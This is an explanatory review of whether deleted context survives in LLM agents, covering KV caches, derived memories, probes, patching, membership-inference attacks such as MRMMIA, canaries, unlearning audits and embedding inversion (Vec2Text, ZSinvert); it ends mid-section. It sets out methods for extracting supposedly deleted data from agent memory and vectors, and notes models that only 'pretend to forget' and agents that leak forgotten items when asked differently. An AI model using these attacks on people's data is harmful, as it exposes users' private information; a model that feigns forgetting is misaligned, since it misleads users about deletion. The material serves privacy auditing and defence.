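# Can deleted context be recovered? Residual traces in language model activations and agent memory

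## What an agent keeps of what it reads, and what deletion removes

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. It reads messages, files and web pages, calls software tools, and often keeps notes for later sessions. Sometimes it has to forget part of what it has read. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives three typical reasons: a user withdraws consent for the use of a home address, somebody pastes a secret by accident, or a web page turns out to have contained planted instructions. The usual remedy is to delete some text, such as a message, a conversation or a memory entry. By then the agent has already processed the text and may have written about it, so copies of the text and its effects can remain after the original is deleted.

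Reading a message does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so whatever an agent keeps of the message must remain in the text of its context, in stored intermediate computations, or in files and databases. Removing training data from the weights is a separate research problem called machine unlearning.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example of notes that remain after the original message is deleted. Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200, and the assistant confirms it. That evening it writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200", and computes a vector from each so that it can find them again by similarity search. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Alice then deletes her message, but the summary, the fact and the profile entry remain. Not every such note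 will contain the digits. When Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in test conversations, a small model copied the exact secret into at least one of its notes for 14 of them, and the topic of the secret for 22.

### How a transformer reads text

The models behind these agents are transformers, which process text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The digits 74200 might be one token or several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. Each layer produces a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

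Information moves between tokens through attention. From the hidden state of token $i$, a layer computes three further vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result is

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i^{\top} k_j).$$

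An earlier token's key helps determine how much weight a later token gives it, and its value is what the later token takes from it. The condition $j \le i$ makes attention causal, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The assistant writes the word "thanks" after Alice's message. The first layer computes the key and value for "thanks" from the word alone. Attention then mixes in some of the values from the code's digits, and the second layer computes the word's next key and value from that mixture. From then on, the vectors for "thanks" depend on the code. Information about the code can therefore reach a later token directly from the digits or indirectly through "thanks".

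The architecture guarantees that this dependence exists, but not that it is large. The weight on the digits may be tiny, and a state that depends on the code may not contain enough information to reconstruct it. Experiments are needed to measure how much information about the code the state contains.

### The KV cache

A model generates its output one token at a time, and each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Serving software stores these vectors in the KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute them. The model handles a request in two stages, which Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* describes for the company's own service. In the prefill stage, the model processes the input (instructions, tool definitions, the conversation so far) and fills the cache. In the output stage, it generates the answer and adds each new token's keys and values to the cache.

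Providers often keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This avoids prefilling that text again. A model retains nothing between requests, so the agent's software has to send the whole conversation at every turn, as Anthropic explains for its coding agent Claude Code. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its cache holds the key and value arrays but not the tokens. A text search of that cache for "74200" would therefore find nothing, even while the cache held states that the model had computed from the code.

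These states are short-lived by database standards. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes or an optional one hour, renewed with each reuse. Under its zero-data-retention terms, Anthropic holds the states in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire. OpenAI keeps entries for a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its newer models, and may keep them longer. On some older models, it can keep them for up to 24 hours.

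### Prefix, deleted span and suffix

What a deletion does to the cache depends on where the deleted text was. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the processed context as $x = p \oplus e \oplus s$, where $\oplus$ means joining end to end, $e$ is the span to erase, $p$ is the prefix before it and $s$ is the suffix after it. Suppose the context is 1,000 tokens long and Alice's message is tokens 401 to 412.

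- The prefix is tokens 1 to 400. Causal attention never let them draw on the code, so their cached states stay exactly right when the message goes. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, confirmed this by changing one field in a prompt: the states before the field differed by exactly 0.0.
- The span is the 12 tokens of the message itself. Software can drop their states along with the text.
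- The suffix is the remaining 588 tokens, the assistant's reply and everything since. The model computed their states with the code in view, and without the message it would have computed different ones.

The cached states of the tokens after a span can affect a model's answer more than the span's own states. One of Li's prompts contained a rule that the agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", followed by the order's actual status. During prefill, the model computed what the status implied and stored that conclusion in the states of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. When Li refreshed only the status field's keys and values, the model still decided based on the old status, unless it reasoned step by step before answering.

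The exact remedy is full recomputation, which keeps the states of $p$, discards those of $s$, and runs prefill on $s$ again without $e$. The attention work is of order $|s|(|p|+|s|)$, so it depends on the length of the suffix and hardly at all on the length of the deleted message. Removing 12 tokens from the example means processing 588 again. In a session that has run for days, that number could be much larger, which explains the interest in shortcuts.

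Services that reuse only identical prefixes do this recomputation automatically. Once Alice's message is missing from the request, the stored states after that point no longer match, so the service must reprocess the rest. The old entry may remain in the cache, unused, until it expires. Contaminated suffix states keep affecting answers mainly where software edits a cache in place, or where a session keeps using its existing cache after someone deletes a record elsewhere.

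Recomputation also doesn't remove deleted information that the suffix repeats. If the assistant replied "Got it, 74200", the code is still in the reply when the model processes the suffix again.

### The memory loop

Outside the model, many agents keep a long-term memory in a database. Ameur and colleagues describe the cycle that memory frameworks such as mem0, an open-source package, go through:

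1. New messages arrive, and the framework searches the store for related memories.
2. It shows those memories to a language model, together with the new messages and a few recent ones.
3. The model writes new memories: extracted facts, updates to older facts, or summaries.
4. The framework computes a memory embedding for each one, a fixed-length vector that places texts of similar meaning close together, and adds it to an index.
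5. When a later question resembles a stored memory, the framework puts that memory into the prompt, and the model answers from it.

Step 2 makes deletion difficult because the model writes new memories with old ones in its input, so some memories are derived from others. Alice's message is a source record, and the summary, the fact and the profile entry are derived memories. The profile entry comes from the message through another derived memory, so a search for notes made directly from her message would miss it. Derived memories are also numerous. On conversations from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues for testing memory, Ameur and colleagues' model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns.

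An ordinary store may not record any of these links. A stored fact can paraphrase a message without reusing any of its distinctive words, and a summary can repeat a detail from an older summary that nobody thinks to check.

### Where the code sits, and what each deletion does

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, note that a single item can leave derivatives in dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, general lessons that the agent has drawn, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records. For Alice's code the list would run roughly as follows:

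- the original message, in the live context and in the saved chat history
- the assistant's reply, and any plan or tool call that used the code
- the cached states of the message and of everything after it
- the summary, the fact and the profile entry
- the memory embeddings of all of these, from which an attacker may be able to recover much of the text
- leftovers in storage, such as unused database pages, index files that only mark a vector as deleted, logs and backups

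Five operations pass for deletion in practice, and they reach different parts of this list.

| Operation | Message and reply | Cached states | Derived memories and their vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the message from the context | Message leaves the context; reply stays | Suffix recomputed at the next request if the service matches exact prefixes | Stay |
| Evicting the message's cache entries | Both stay in the history | Span goes; suffix stays | Stay |
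| Deleting a record from memory | Both stay in the running session | Stay | That record goes; others stay |
| Compacting the history | Both leave the context | New states, computed from a summary | Stay, and the new summary may repeat the code |
| Telling the model to forget | Both stay | Stay | Stay, unless the request triggers a deletion tool |

Dropping a message usually changes only what the model sees next. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that replaces old tool results with placeholder text before the prompt reaches the model. The developer's application keeps the unedited history. When developers combine the feature with a memory tool, the model gets a warning as the prompt nears the clearing threshold, so it can first save important content to its memory files. This helps an agent that is running out of room, but it also means the agent may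 copy a secret into those files just before the feature clears it from the prompt.

Evicting the digits' cache entries removes their keys and values but leaves those of the suffix unchanged. When Yao and colleagues tried this on three sets of agent tasks, the target still leaked in 13%, 63% and 93% of episodes.

Consumer products let users delete records, and their help pages are fairly open about what deletion does and doesn't remove. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. To remove a saved memory properly, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat, then check the other places where the information appears. Logs of deleted memories may remain for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude's memory entries currently also survive the deletion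 of the conversation they came from, though users can delete the entries one by one. In Claude's older memory design, still in place for some enterprise customers, the system updates its overall summary within 24 hours to reflect the deletion of a conversation.

Even the text of a deleted memory can remain in storage. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete function writes the memory's old text into a history table.

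Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, mostly to save space. The default prompt in Anthropic's developer kit includes an instruction to preserve user preferences and "domain-specific details that aren't obvious", a description that fits a door code well. A developer can read that summary and look for the code. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward. It isn't meant to be read by people, so a developer can't check it in the same way.

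Telling the model to forget is the weakest of the five, unless the product turns the request into a real deletion, as ChatGPT and Claude can do for saved memories. Otherwise, the request only adds another instruction to a context that still contains the code. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), an early study of a related technique, trained models to withhold particular knowledge on request. It describes these models as ones that "pretend to forget", because they still formed the answer internally and switched to a refusal only at the last layer.

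### Three meanings of "still there"

After Alice's deletion, the assistant may still say the code, someone with access to the stored state may be able to recover it, and it may still change what the assistant does. One of these can be true of an agent while another is false.

Whether an agent reveals information it was told to forget depends heavily on how somebody asks, so silence on one question is poor evidence that the information is gone. Yao and colleagues told agents to forget an item and then gave them an ordinary task. On one set of tasks the agents never revealed the item, but those tasks gave them no reason to mention it. When the researchers tried six differently worded ways to draw the item out, including asking what the agent had been told to forget, they recovered it in every episode they tested this way.

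A person with the database, a backup or the cached states can look for the code directly, without going through the assistant. Researchers do this with probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors) or by testing whether a particular item had been present. Lin and colleagues point to MemCut, a benchmark that tests separately whether ordinary retrieval still returns the information and whether a reader can extract it when given the surviving objects. The results can differ because a system can hide a memory from search while leaving it intact in a file.

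Changed behaviour is the hardest trace to see, because it can persist after the digits are gone. For example, an assistant that knew the code might have arranged for a courier to let himself in on Friday. Removing "74200" from every file would not cancel the visit. Yao and colleagues measured a similar effect. A user ruled out one of two nearly equivalent service providers and later revoked that preference, and the agent then had to choose a provider. Agents that had undergone no forgetting avoided the excluded provider every time, as did agents whose memory record had been deleted and agents instructed to forget. Agents that lost the source text but kept the model's own notes avoided it 80% of the time. None of the agents stated the revoked reason, so a check for forbidden words would not have caught any of them.

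Those percentages need a comparison, because an agent that had never seen the preference would sometimes pick the same provider anyway. In this test it did so 32% of the time, which is why the 80% is evidence of a residue. The natural comparison for any deletion is a never-exposed twin, an agent with the same model and the same other messages that never read the deleted item.

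## How recovery is tested: probes, membership inference and unlearning audits

Most of the tests used to compare an agent with its never-exposed twin come from older fields. Probes come from the study of what neural networks represent, membership inference from privacy research, and unlearning audits from attempts to remove training data from a model's weights. Any of these tests can produce false positives or miss real traces.

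### Reading information out of hidden states

A probe takes a hidden state and predicts some piece of information from it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the word "thanks" after Alice's message still carries her door code. She runs the model on several thousand conversations that differ only in the code, saves the hidden state of "thanks" at one layer each time, and trains a probe to predict the code's first digit. The simplest probe is linear. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

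$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c^{\top} h + b_c),$$

with a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each possible digit $c$. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the language model alone. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on conversations outside its training set.

That count has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is 10% when all ten digits are equally common. If 30% of the codes start with a 1, a probe that always answers "1" scores 30% without using its input. Small test sets also add noise. On 200 conversations, an uninformed probe's score typically varies by about two percentage points around 10%, so a result of 13% is weak evidence of recovery.

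A small neural network used as a probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict the labels, which a probe can do only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe and a small network both identified parts of speech about 97% of the time, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the network's was under 5. The network's high accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence that the language model encodes parts of speech.

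The split between training and test data can mislead in a similar way. If the study uses only 50 door codes and all 50 occur in both sets, the probe can learn to tell 50 patterns apart without learning how the model represents digits. Such a probe would still matter to Alice if an attacker had a list of 50 likely codes. To show that somebody could read an unknown code, the researcher has to keep the test codes out of training and have the probe predict them digit by digit. The researcher should also run the probe on conversations in which the model never saw the code. If the probe succeeds there too, it is getting the answer from somewhere else in the experiment.

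A successful probe says more than a failed one. Nothing computed from $h$ can contain more information about the code $Y$ than $h$ itself does, which in the notation of information theory is

$$I(Y; h) \ge I(Y; \hat{y}).$$

The state therefore contains at least as much information about the code as the probe recovers from it. If the probe fails, the code may still be recoverable, because it could be stored at another layer or token, or in a form that this probe couldn't learn from this many examples.

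### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical properties from the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy at reading a property did not predict how much the model's performance depended on that property.

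Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention, and the usual one is activation patching. For Alice's code it would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the conversation with the code 74200 and save its hidden states (run A).
2. Run it on the same conversation with the code 31865 (run B).
3. Repeat run B, but overwrite the hidden state of "thanks" at one layer with the saved state from run A, and let the model continue from there.
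4. Ask for the code and measure how far the answer has moved towards 74200.

One common measure $m$ is the model's raw score for "7" as the next token minus its score for "3". The size of the effect is then

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B},$$

which is 0 if the swap did nothing and 1 if it moved the score all the way to run A's. Li's refresh of the order-status field was an intervention of this kind.

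Patching can miss a trace when several tokens carry copies of it, because the model can still use the other copies after one is swapped. Swapping groups of states together helps with this. Patching can also produce a misleading positive result, because the patched run combines states that no real conversation would produce together. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching one chosen direction within a hidden state can change the output through a normally inactive pathway.

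Which result matters more depends on why the context was deleted. If Alice fears that somebody will steal the cache, a probe that recovers her code matters even if the model never uses the code, because the thief can train a probe too. If she wants a withdrawn preference to stop affecting the agent's choices, it matters more whether the model still uses that preference.

### Tools that put activations into words

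A probe tests only for the information its designer chose. Newer tools generate plain-text descriptions of a hidden state, which could help when nobody knows what form a trace will take.

An activation oracle is a copy of the language model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about hidden states inserted into its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training questions with known answers, some about a hidden system prompt and some about the tokens just before or after the one whose state is inserted. Recovering the preceding tokens from a state is close to what a deletion test needs.

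Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One turns a hidden state $h$ into a text $z$, and the other tries to rebuild $h$ from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

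where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt state. In the versions they evaluated, the reconstruction accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the original states.

An explanation can be wrong even when the hidden state can be reconstructed well from it. Explanations usually get the theme right but often get details wrong. Given a passage about a dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. In Alice's case, an explanation that mentions a door code would be some evidence that the topic survives, but the digits could easily be invented. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading explanations for themes and tries to corroborate them by independent methods before fully trusting them. In one such check, which resembles patching, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an explanation suggesting that the model planned to end a couplet with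 "rabbit", edited it to say "mouse", and pushed the hidden state in the corresponding direction. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in a hidden state and whether the oracle can express it. The oracle's stated confidence may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that, for one type of oracle, stated confidence did not reflect the signs of uncertainty in the oracle's own activations.

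In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that one reason for Anthropic to develop tools that inspect activations is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a deletion test, they are better suited to suggesting where traces might remain than to certifying that none do.

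### Membership inference

Membership inference starts from a candidate. The tester already has a particular record, such as "Alice's door code is 74200", and wants to know whether the system holds it. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, write the problem as a choice between two situations that differ only in whether the record is in the collection from which the system builds its prompts. In statistical terms:

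- $H_0$: the record is absent.
- $H_1$: the record is present.

The tester questions the system, computes a score $s$ from its answers, and concludes that the record is present if $s$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Two error statistics describe such a test:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Pr(s \ge \gamma \mid H_1), \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \Pr(s \ge \gamma \mid H_0).$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of present records that the test detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of absent records that it wrongly reports as present. Raising the score threshold lowers both rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen present record scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

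Attacks of this kind on the pretraining data of language models do little better than guessing. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that text in the context is easier to detect because the model has just processed it. In one of their attacks, the tester sends only the first few words of a document and a question about the rest. If the service has the document, its search may find the full text and add it to the prompt. The model can then answer a question that should be impossible to answer from the opening words alone. Correct answers count most towards the score when the opening is shortest.

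In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular documents were in a retrieval database, which a system searches for text to put into its prompts. They asked five open questions per document and checked whether the claims in the answers followed from that document. The method reached an AUC of 0.991. It had not yet been tried on the short, overlapping notes in an agent's memory.

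### MRMMIA, an attack on a chat agent's memory

*MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) tests whether a given statement is in a chat agent's memory store. Memories are harder to test for than documents because they are short and an agent can often guess one from the others. A yes-or-no question would therefore produce many false alarms.

A language model writes five questions about different details of each candidate statement, without giving away the answers, and adds a follow-up such as "How do you know that?" For "Alice bought a blue backpack at Target", the questions include what she bought at Target and where she bought the backpack. A second language model scores each reply 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A reply with the right detail but a vague or inferred reason gets at most 0.33. The attack averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold.

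Chen and colleagues also tested attackers with more access. One type can see the probabilities of the words in the agent's reply, and another can see those probabilities and the memories that the agent retrieved. With everything available, the score over $K$ questions is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,r_i + \log \bar{P}_i + \max_{\ell} g_{i\ell}\,\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the score for reply $i$, $\log \bar{P}_i$ is the average log-probability of its words, and $g_{i\ell}$ is a score for how closely retrieved memory $\ell$ matches the candidate. The default weights on the three terms are all 1.

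Tests of the attack covered two memory systems, mem0 and MemGPT, with a 7-billion-parameter model and three collections of conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who saw only the replies detected between 45% and 91% of the stored statements, and one who also saw the retrieved memories detected between 86% and 99%. Without the follow-up questions, detection from replies alone fell to zero at the same false positive rate. Instructing the agent not to reveal or confirm its memories barely helped, lowering detection from 72% to 69% in one test with mem0.

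An attack can have a high AUC and still fail to detect stored statements at a low false positive rate. In the same setting, an earlier attack that used yes-or-no questions had an AUC of 0.97 but detected none of the stored statements at a false positive rate of 1%. It usually ranked a stored statement above an absent one, but no threshold separated the stored statements from the absent ones that the agent could guess.

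Even 91% detection with 1% false positives can be weak evidence about a single case. If $\pi$ is the share of tested records that are really present, the share of positive results that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a company audits 100,000 deletions, of which 100 failed and left the record in place. Applying the best replies-only results from Chen and colleagues gives:

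| False positive rate | Failed deletions found | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 34 | 100 | 25% |

If half the deletions had failed, 99% of the positive results at the looser threshold would be correct. The stricter threshold makes each positive result more believable but misses two thirds of the failures. An auditor could use the looser threshold to choose cases for direct inspection of the database, but it would be a poor basis for telling a particular user that her deletion had failed.

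MRMMIA tests intact memory, since Chen and colleagues placed the statements directly in the store and removed nothing before questioning the agent. A real deletion could be harder to judge. In two of their three collections, they assigned whole conversations or events to the "stored" or the "absent" group, so the statements most closely related to an absent one were absent too. When Alice deletes one message, other notes from the same conversation usually remain, and the agent may be able to guess more from them. Under their main definition, a statement also counts as stored only if a memory matches it exactly. A profile entry that mentions the door code among other things would not count, even though the agent could answer every question about the code from it.

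### Canaries and exposure

Researchers can plant a canary, a random string, in the data and look for it later. An agent that produces a long canary exactly is very unlikely to have guessed it, which removes much of the doubt about where the answer came from.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a measure that can detect a canary even if the model never says it. They planted random numbers in training data, then ranked every possible number by how likely the trained model considered it. For a canary $r$ from a set $R$ of equally likely possibilities,

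$$\mathrm{exposure}(r) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \mathrm{rank}(r).$$

There are 100,000 five-digit door codes, so exposure can range from 0 to about 16.6 bits. If the real code ranks 97th, its exposure is about 10 bits. A model with no information about a randomly chosen code would rank it that high only about one time in a thousand. The same calculation works for text in an agent's context if the researcher can see the model's probabilities. It also measures partial information, which a search for the exact string would miss.

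The calculation is valid only if the canary is random. People choose codes like 12345 and their birth years, which a model will rank highly even if it never saw Alice's message. Canary tests can also understate what remains, because a search for the exact string misses notes that keep only a secret's topic, as some notes did in the experiment by Ameur and colleagues.

### Audits of unlearned weights

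Researchers who remove training data from model weights have the longest experience with failed deletions. Their standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch without the data. Since training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set $T$ of possible models,

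$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(U \in T)}{\Pr(R \in T)} \le e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the model after removal and $R$ is the retrained one. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two have the same distribution, and no test could tell them apart better than chance.

Retraining a large language model for every deletion would be too expensive, so audits often use a smaller-scale substitute. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and taught a model facts about them through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. They could then fine-tune another copy without the facts about some of those authors and compare the unlearned models with it. None of the unlearning methods they tried was effective by this standard.

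Many audits tested only whether the model still answered questions about the removed material, but a model can stop answering without losing the information. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time by rephrasing questions and reading candidate answers from intermediate layers. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran only the ordinary tests, but first stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. The share of "forgotten" knowledge that the models retained rose from an average of 21% to 83%, because the unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of it.

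Relearning is a more demanding test, in which the auditor fine-tunes the model on a little material related to what it was supposed to forget and checks whether the rest comes back. The result can mislead if the new material teaches the answers, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be worked out from those. Keeping test codes out of a probe's training set serves the same purpose. For facts from the original training, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

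Newer results have mostly confirmed the problem. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Models that had never learned the material resisted this fine-tuning much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. The models could still use the same information when it was in their context, so filtering the training data doesn't protect against what an agent reads later. Membership inference is still used to check unlearning, but Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as a heuristic check.

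Context deletion is easier to audit than unlearning because the weights never changed. Instead of a retrained model, the auditor can use a never-exposed twin for comparison, often created by running the agent again without the deleted item. The auditor can also use hints in place of relearning, which takes more compute. If both agents are given the first two digits of Alice's code, the twin has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the other three. An agent that completes the code much more often than that still has some trace of it, even if it never answered the direct question.

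## Text recovered from memory embeddings

Deleting the text of one of the assistant's notes about Alice's door code may leave the vector computed from it in the database. This happens when software blanks the text without recomputing the embedding. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares this deletion mode with others. It also happens when a database hides a deleted vector from searches but leaves it in its index files.

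The vector for "Alice's door code is 74200" is a list of perhaps 768 or 1,536 numbers, none of which stands for a particular digit. Some companies have sent outside database services only vectors, in the belief that nobody could turn them back into text. The model that computes the vectors, called an encoder, has no reverse gear. But an attacker who holds a vector $e$ can usually run the encoder $\phi$ forwards on any text she likes, because most systems use a public model or a paid online service. She can then look for the text whose vector is most similar to the stolen one:

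$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and different texts rarely have the same vector. Trying every possible sentence would take too long, so recovering the text requires an efficient way to search.

### Vec2Text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a search method called Vec2Text. It works as follows:

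1. A language model trained on millions of pairs of texts and vectors reads $e$ and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the encoder on the guess to get its vector, $\hat{e}$.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives $e$, $\hat{e}$, the difference $e - \hat{e}$ and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main tests. A more thorough version, beam search, keeps several guesses at each round and continues from those whose vectors are closest to $e$.

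One example is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, with a similarity of 0.85. The second had the right year but the wrong day and town, although its similarity was already 0.99. The third was right except for a comma, and the fourth was exact. The gist came before the details, which matters for a five-digit secret.

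Most of the improvement depends on step 2. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction raised exact recovery from 1.5% to 52.0%, but a corrector that wasn't given the vectors of its own guesses reached only 4.2%.

The table gives the share of texts that Morris and colleagues recovered exactly. GTR-base is an openly available encoder, and text-embedding-ada-002 was a commercial one from OpenAI.

| Encoder | Text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
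|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Longer texts are harder to recover, probably because a vector has the same number of entries however long the text is. An inexact reconstruction can still reveal much of the text. At 81 tokens, the best reconstructions scored 84 out of 100 on token F1, which measures how many words two texts share regardless of order. On hospital notes with made-up patient names, Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

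### What the reproduction found

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published Vec2Text models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They recovered the exact text for 94.0% of 32-token texts from GTR-base vectors and 8.1% of 81-token texts from the OpenAI vectors, very close to the original figures.

They could not check the 60.9% because the model behind it was never released. The released model, which was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, exactly recovered only 4.8% of texts cut to 32 tokens. They concluded that Vec2Text is sensitive to length, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model reconstructed Quora questions, which average about 16 tokens, almost word for word. Results on several other collections were well below the original ones. For example, reconstructions of Natural Questions passages scored 15 instead of 33 on BLEU, a 100-point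 measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Some of these gaps may come from different model versions and sample sizes.

The reproduction also tested leaked passwords, which resemble a door code more than web passages do. Vec2Text, which had not been trained on passwords, recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "mafia4", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI vectors. It recovered none from GTR-base vectors.

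Those vectors encoded only a password. Numbers inside a longer record seem harder to recover. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) applied Vec2Text to the vectors of deleted records, including 1,000 invented patient records. It recovered 49.9% of the surnames but none of the birth dates or medical record numbers. As a control, they also ran it on 200 random vectors. The output contained a person's name 42% of the time but never a surname from the test records, so the correct surnames were not due to chance.

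### ZSinvert, which needs no inverter for each encoder

Vec2Text requires a separate pair of models for each encoder, and training them takes days. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, which removes that requirement. An ordinary language model, prompted with "tell me a story", proposes likely next words. The attacker runs the encoder on each extended text, keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the target, and extends those. The attacker then repeats the search with a prompt asking for a sentence similar to the rough text from the first search. In a third stage, a small correction model combines several rough versions into one better guess. Zhang and colleagues trained that model once, in ten minutes, on reconstructions from a single encoder, and it also improved the results for three others.

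They then tried the first two stages on emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. Using the first 32 tokens of each email, they reported a leakage rate of 82% to 92%, depending on the encoder. In one email, the sender was printing something about St. Lucie County and was excited about a picture making money. The reconstruction was ungrammatical but mentioned St. Lucie, the printing, the picture and the money.

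This leakage rate is a much looser measure than Vec2Text's 92% exact recovery. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 the original email and the reconstruction, and asked whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. A reconstruction that revealed only that somebody had been promoted would count. Token F1 on the same emails ranged from 22 to 64, and the encoder with the highest leakage rate (92%) had the lowest F1. The study gives no leakage rate for reconstructions paired with the wrong emails, which would show GPT-4's false positive rate. For Alice, a leak in this sense could mean that an attacker learns only that she has a door code, or that she sent the assistant a message about her front door.

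Both methods need access to the encoder. An attacker without it can use leaked pairs of texts and vectors instead. Every attack surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) requires encoder access or leaked pairs. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) used 8,000 leaked pairs to train an imitation of the hidden encoder, then trained an inverter on the imitation. The reconstructed wording was poor, but on clinical notes they could identify attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. A stolen memory database could easily supply such pairs, because it still holds both the texts and the vectors of undeleted memories.

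### Commercial encoders in 2026

GTR-base and text-embedding-ada-002 are now old models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base for comparison. Text-embedding-3-small is relevant to agents because *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of deletion in agent memory, used it for every memory system that needed an encoder.

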